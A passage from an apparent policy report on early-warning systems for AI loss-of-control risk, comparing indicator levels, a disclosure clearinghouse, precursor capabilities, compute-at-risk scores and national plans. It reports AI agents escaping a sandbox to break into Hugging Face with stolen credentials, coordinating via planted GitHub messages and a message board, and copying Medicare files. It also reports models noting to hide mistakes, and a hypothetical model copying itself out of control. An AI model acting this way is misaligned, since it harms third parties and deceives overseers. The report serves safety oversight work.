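With only 122 runs, the 95% interval for the rate is about 4.5% to 14.4%. The rate also differed greatly between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5–14% |

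The overall figure depends on how often AISI ran each model. The intervals are also too narrow because they treat the runs as independent, but one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub with instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by Mythos 5.

The 8.2% figure comes from a test with conditions unlike those of ordinary uses, such as summarising a document with a public chatbot. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and given the agents open internet access. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. Their task was to break into a simulated network, and in some runs a faulty prompt made this seem impossible by legitimate means.

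Anthropic's first search of its old tests found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, a rate about 2,000 times lower than AISI's. The difference is weak evidence of which organisation's tests were safer, because Anthropic searched a much wider range of runs and counted only intrusions into real organisations, while AISI counted any serious action outside the task.

Sampling is also a poor way to find very rare events. If something happens once in 10,000 runs, a sample of 122 will almost certainly miss it, and a tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Public databases are better for showing that such an event is possible, because millions of users are in effect searching for it. To learn how often it happens in ordinary use, someone would have to check a large random sample of the companies' logs.

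## Proposed warning indicators and plans for acting on them

Records of past incidents become a warning system only when people agree in advance which signs to watch for and who must respond. Four proposals for AI make these choices very differently:

| Design | What people watch | Who watches | What raises the alarm | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control levels | Seven kinds of AI behaviour | A think tank, using documented cases | Cases become more common or more serious | The levels assign nobody |
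| Clearinghouse | Dangerous capabilities | Developers, researchers, government testers | A government coordinator judges a report important | Agencies assigned to each kind of threat |
| Earlier-stage capabilities | Skills that a dangerous capability depends on | Developers | A test finds one of the skills | The developer and the safety institutes it informs |
| Bank-style safety buffers | Computing power, autonomy, reach, testing | Developers and outside evaluators | A score crosses a threshold, or two companies share a weakness | The developer and independent working groups |

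### Levels for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies call indications and warning. Analysts list indicators, which are behaviours that would in theory signal a threat, and then look for indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. The institute, an American think tank, chose seven indicators:

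- **Scheming:** a system covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to behave as intended.
- **Manipulation:** it exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to get round human control.
- **Deception:** it systematically gives people false beliefs.
- **Self-preservation:** it acts to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains access, data or human help beyond its limits.
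- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it competently pursues an unintended goal that worked in training but fails or causes harm in a new situation.
- **Drift:** its safe behaviour erodes over successive deployments.

The warning level depends on where these behaviours appear and how serious they are:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or production (ordinary use) |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
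| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern across different deployments |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised; corrective measures ineffective; harm at scale |

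The public cases of 2026 fit several levels, depending on how one reads the definitions:

| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models write notes in training that tell them to hide mistakes | 1: seen only in training | 4: strategic concealment |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 1: began in a controlled evaluation | 4: three indicators in one case |
| An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 1: began in research and testing | 4: copied files count as measurable harm |
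| Users report hundreds of agents that deceive or disobey them | 2: rare among all uses | 4: widespread |

How to classify the Hugging Face attack depends largely on whether a test still counts as a controlled evaluation once an agent has left its sandbox. The victims' systems were certainly in production. It is also unclear whether level 4 requires all four of its conditions or only one. The agents used stolen credentials, coordinated through a message board and looked for the answers to a test they were supposed to solve. The attack therefore arguably meets the condition of three indicators, although it is a single case rather than a widespread problem.

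"Measurable harm" is just as open to interpretation. One can count the files the Medicare agent copied, but nobody has shown that the copying hurt anyone.

The evidence supports at least level 3, because users of different agents described similar behaviour in ordinary use. Level 5 does not fit, because Hugging Face shut the agents out and the companies could stop their tests. That leaves little room on the scale to show a worsening situation. Ten thousand incidents and a million could both be "widespread", so the number could double several times without changing the level. Rating each indicator separately, with incidents per test run as one of the criteria, would make growth visible. Each level would also need an action and someone responsible for taking it.

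### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wants the US government to set up an office that receives reports of what AI models can do. The institute's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* divides the work among three groups. Finders, such as developers and independent researchers, report a capability that could help attackers or defenders. A coordinator passes on the noteworthy reports. Defenders, mostly government agencies, analyse them and prepare a response.

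Suppose a researcher finds that a public model can break into a type of server that many hospitals use. If she tells only the model's developer, the developer can strengthen the model's safeguards, but the hospitals remain exposed to anyone with a similar model. A coordinator could alert the health and cybersecurity agencies, which could get the servers repaired.

IAPS recommends that Congress create the coordinator and that either Congress or the president choose a lead agency for each group of defenders. Developers would set up a procedure for outside researchers to submit reports, modelled on how software companies accept reports of security flaws. Finders would also need a common vocabulary so that the coordinator could compare their reports.

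Britain already has something similar for hacking, since the NCSC issued advice on the day AISI published its Zero Energy results. But the two organisations had worked together on the test, so a report from an unknown researcher would probably take longer to check.

The clearinghouse has no fixed threshold, so the coordinator must judge when to raise the alarm. It is also designed to handle reports about capabilities rather than incidents. The Medicare intrusion would have reached it only if somebody had treated the intrusion as evidence of what the model could do. A coordinator also adds a step unless finders report to it directly. In Australia, much of the delay inside the government came after the first agency had confirmed the problem.

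### Skills that come before a red line

A clearinghouse may hear of a capability only once it is dangerous. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes watching for the skills a model must acquire first. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, calls these "but for" skills because the dangerous action would be impossible without them. It arranges them in zones that lead from basic abilities to a red line, the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

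Developers would tell a government safety institute as soon as they found such a skill, before releasing the model. The institute would protect the information more strictly the closer the skill was to the red line, and would alert foreign institutes that could keep the information secure. Companies could also use the zones as tripwires, so that each new skill required stronger safeguards.

The absence of a necessary skill is much stronger evidence than its presence. Suppose 10% of new models will develop a dangerous hacking ability, which requires that they first have a certain skill. If 60% of the other models also have the skill, finding it raises a model's chance of developing the ability from 10% to only 16%. If 20% of the others have it, the chance rises to 36%. If a reliable test does not find the skill, the model does not yet have the dangerous ability, provided the ability depends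 on that skill. However, cheap supporting software can sometimes provide what a model lacks.

Precursors also give little warning if a new model passes several zones at once, as GPT-6 Astra may have done when it solved Zero Energy. Scoring the steps within that test might still have shown how close earlier models had come, which is a good reason to measure precursors even when they give no clear alarm.

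### Measuring compute at risk

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) contains the most detailed design. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have required banks to hold more capital against riskier assets and have watched for risks that build up across many banks at once. Mehta would treat AI systems that companies use internally in a similar way, with more testing and tighter restrictions for riskier systems.

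The main measure is effective compute at risk (ECAR), a rough estimate of how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used in training. A measures autonomy from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system seen so far in the industry. R measures reach on the same scale, where 1 matches the most widely deployed system so far.

Mehta's example is Model X, an imaginary research agent with about 400 users inside one company. It can write to a software pipeline that feeds the company's other systems, which increases its reach.

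| Input | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3 × 10^26 operations | – |
| A | 0.70 | 0.55–0.85 |
| R | 0.15 | 0.10–0.25 |

The best estimate of ECAR is 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15, or about 3.2 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the regulator uses the upper ends of the ranges and gets 6.4 × 10^25. This is above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10^25, so Model X falls into the highest risk tier. The best estimate is below the threshold, so using the upper ends gives the company a sensible incentive to disclose more.

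Two other scores then show whether the safeguards match the risk. Red-team hours, the time that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, count for less if the experts work for the company or have limited access. Model X's 1,680 hours shrink to 588, short of the 1,000 required. Its alignment robustness score, which measures how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, is 0.62 against a minimum of 0.75. The company would have to suspend the agent's access to the pipeline, add no users or tools, isolate it more strictly and pay for an independent evaluation. (All the thresholds are placeholders.)

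The inputs are hard to measure. A company can count its training operations, but effective compute usually also includes gains from better algorithms, which outsiders can estimate only roughly. Autonomy and reach have no natural units. Using the lower ends of both ranges would give Model X an ECAR of 1.7 × 10^25, about a quarter of the upper figure, so the tier depends on the assessor's judgement. Mehta proposes standard tables for assigning the two values, but nobody has yet tested whether different assessors would agree.

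A more basic problem is that the scale is relative. If every company's agents became twice as autonomous, each company would keep the same A, because the most autonomous company would still score 1. The score would miss the kind of industry-wide change that the system is supposed to detect. Mehta partly compensates by also tracking benchmark trends and tests of dangerous capabilities.

The formula would also have underrated the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They were supposed to be in a sealed sandbox, which puts R near zero. Mehta sets a small minimum R for powerful models to avoid this, but with C at 3 × 10^26, A at 1 and R at 0.05, ECAR would be only 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator could raise the score once the agents reached the internet, but only if OpenAI reported it.

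Companies could also game the scores, as banks have done with their own risk models. International rules now stop a bank's own estimate from falling below 72.5% of the figure a standard method gives. If AI regulators copied that percentage and their standard ECAR for Model X was 6.4 × 10^25, the company could report 4.6 × 10^25 and avoid the top tier. It could also meet the requirement for red-team hours by having its own staff do about 1,400 more, which is less than one person's working year. Mehta would discount hours that repeat earlier tests and give outsiders the right to audit the scores.

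A simpler part of the proposal, having a government coordinator compare reports from different companies, looks more useful. The coordinator would raise an alarm if, say, the same jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) worked on two companies' models within one reporting period. No single company could see that pattern, and detecting it requires no estimate of autonomy. Independent working groups would then follow plans they had already agreed. Mehta suggests two US agencies as coordinator but notes that neither can currently require companies to report AI incidents, so the system would have to start as a voluntary pilot.

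### National plans in Britain, China and the United States

The measures Britain announced on 12 October 2026 are less definite than the headline of Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) suggests. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government will "explore" strengthening a cybersecurity bill to cover loss of control and will "look at" how to identify and report near misses. AISI and the NCSC are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The most concrete measure extends two pilots in which AI has helped find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems.

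Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on AI developers. She also warned in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that incident reporting might apply only to victims, such as operators of essential services. That would be a serious flaw, because several victims of the 2026 intrusions had not noticed them.

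British testers' early access to new models is also less secure than it seemed in the spring. According to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, the White House banned British access to the latest models from major American companies, then reversed the ban after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against it. A warning system that relies on this access could lose its best source of information at short notice.

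China has gone further in adding AI to its existing emergency system. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases as threats to monitor and prevent. Chinese law divides the handling of emergencies into four phases, which a national standards committee applied to generative AI in September 2025:

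1. **Prevention and preparedness:** companies invest in emergency plans before anything goes wrong.
2. **Monitoring and early warning:** they watch continuously for incidents, if possible with automated checks of what goes into and comes out of a model.
3. **Response and rescue:** they act quickly once they identify an emergency.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction:** they review how well they responded.

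The committee's guidelines also define ten incident categories and four severity levels. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, while preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. The rules on registration and safety assessment apply to services offered to the public, so they probably would not cover an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

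The paper proposes filling part of the gap by requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to safeguards at each level of capability. A voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already does something similar. Its "yellow lines" call for more oversight before a model reaches a red line, much like Apollo's zones.

In the United States, the most practical proposals concern how the government would find out about a danger. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose AI speeds up research tenfold, where some employees are alarmed but do not know whom to contact. The paper recommends regular government interviews with staff at AI companies, a hotline run by people who understand AI, and inspectors based inside the companies, as in nuclear power plants. A new emergency unit would forecast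 dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers, and the government would set triggers for action in advance and rehearse its response.

Interviews and resident inspectors would help with the kind of failure that occurred at OpenAI, where one team knew about the agents' message board but the rest of the company did not. An inspector who talked to several teams might have made the connection. A hotline would have helped less, because someone has to recognise an emergency before reporting it.

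### What 24 countries have in place

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares how well 24 countries had prepared for AI risks by the end of August 2026. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and its contributors include several large Chinese technology companies and foreign academics. The assessors used public records to grade each country on 22 capabilities from S (the best) to D, where S or A means "relatively stable arrangements".

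| Capability | Countries graded S or A |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 10 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controlling deployment, including suspension | 5 |

Many more countries are prepared to monitor risks than to receive reports of them or act on them. Even the number prepared to monitor may be too high, because the grade does not measure how quickly an official body would notice a crisis. A country can earn an A if such a body is responsible for AI risks, has published an assessment and has issued a warning since 2024.

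Six countries have reporting channels, legal duties to report and official records of at least one case since 2024, which together are enough for an A. That grade does not require countries to collect reports of near misses, so some of the six may not do so. Similarly, a country can do well on response without having held an exercise if it has a suitable plan and has handled a real incident.

The results rely on what governments publish, so they leave out secret plans and may include plans that would not work. The report does not rank the countries or apply its findings to others, which is reasonable, since only three of the 24 are low- or lower-middle-income.

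### What exercises have found

Few exercises have produced published findings. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talked through an imaginary loss-of-control incident. The exercises confirmed a gap in how people understand the consequences, with AI companies and researchers concentrating on technical details while policymakers often do not know what loss of control means. This finding and Services Australia's handling of OpenAI's email both suggest that an accurate warning could fail because the recipient does not understand it. But the exercises did not show whether the seven indicators would give a warning in time.

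Mehta proposes exercises in which teams would face a theft from an AI company, a compromised training process or a sudden rise in capabilities at several companies. Observers would record how long teams took to classify the first report and how long the intruder remained active. Some teams would use the new system and others existing procedures, so the results could show whether the new system helps.

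Larger exercises could follow a public health model. The World Internet Conference cites Polaris II, an April 2026 exercise in which WHO rehearsed sharing information and moving staff between countries. An AI version could start with an ambiguous email to a public inbox at a weekend, since participants who know a crisis is coming will recognise it too easily.

### Whether to act on weak signals

Supporters of early action argue that a fast crisis may leave no time to gather evidence and then negotiate a response. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. Under the cost-loss rule, a 5% chance can justify cheap, reversible steps but not every expensive one.

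*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the strongest argument for agreeing on those steps beforehand. A company's safety policy covers the company's own actions, but a crisis may also require action from cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments. Without preparation, these groups will have their most important conversations for the first time during the emergency.

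Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. Each of these organisations would file an "if-then" plan for each scenario. In one scenario, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself further. A cloud provider might promise to freeze suspicious accounts for 24 hours and preserve the logs, and the developer might promise to revoke the model's credentials. The registry's staff could then spot gaps, such as a plan that relies on information nobody has agreed to share. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act.

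Most weak signals lead to nothing, which is one reason to wait for confirmation before acting. Mengesha accepts that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards. Companies also have more reason to manipulate an indicator once it can trigger restrictions. Mehta warns that they may hide progress or rush to pass a milestone before stricter rules apply. Government officials could also use a reporting system built for safety to spy on companies or punish those out of political favour. Confirmation protects against rash decisions and helps people choose a response that fits the problem.

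The case for early action is stronger when the measures are brief and private. The hypothetical detector from the start of this report gave 585 alarms for 90 real crises. If each alarm led to a one-day pause in risky tests, companies would lose six or seven days of testing for every crisis caught. Waiting a week for confirmation would let a problem that doubles every three days grow fivefold. Waiting also doesn't prevent gaming, because a company can delay the confirmation too.

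The balance changes when a step is disruptive or hard to undo. Halting a model's release for months could do great damage if the alarm is false, and officials cannot easily withdraw a public warning without losing trust. Even small measures can become permanent if nobody has to justify keeping them. Each agreed step should therefore expire on a fixed date unless new evidence supports an extension. Mehta expects rules that visibly relax in calm periods to survive changes of government better than rules that only tighten.

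### Checking indicators against outcomes

Nobody appears to have published a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for any of the four designs. Mehta's paper reports no experiments. The Institute for Security and Technology has evidence that its seven behaviours occur, but this evidence does not show that they predict a crisis.

The Hugging Face attack allows a rough check, using only what people knew before 11 July:

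- **Loss-of-control levels:** they rely on documented cases, and OpenAI had not yet published its warnings from May and June.
- **Clearinghouse and earlier-stage capabilities:** both could have shown that models were good at hacking, but AISI had already reported that in April. Neither would have revealed that the sandbox leaked.
- **Bank-style buffers:** the sandbox would have kept the ECAR score low. But Mehta's system also asks companies to report attempts to acquire resources or avoid oversight, which would have covered the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI noticed in May.

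The last of these had the best chance, provided that OpenAI's staff had recognised the event as reportable. But one case chosen after the fact is weak evidence. The Sahm rule fit past recessions and still gave a false alarm in 2024. A fair test must also include quiet periods. Even if an indicator gave no false alarms in 24 monthly readings, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 12% a month.

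Researchers can't test the indicators against an AI catastrophe because none has occurred, but they could test the steps that might lead to one. They could check whether models with a precursor skill acquire the dangerous ability sooner than models without it, or whether a rise in near misses usually comes before a rise in break-ins. They would have to set the definitions and thresholds before looking at the results, to avoid choosing ones that fit those results.
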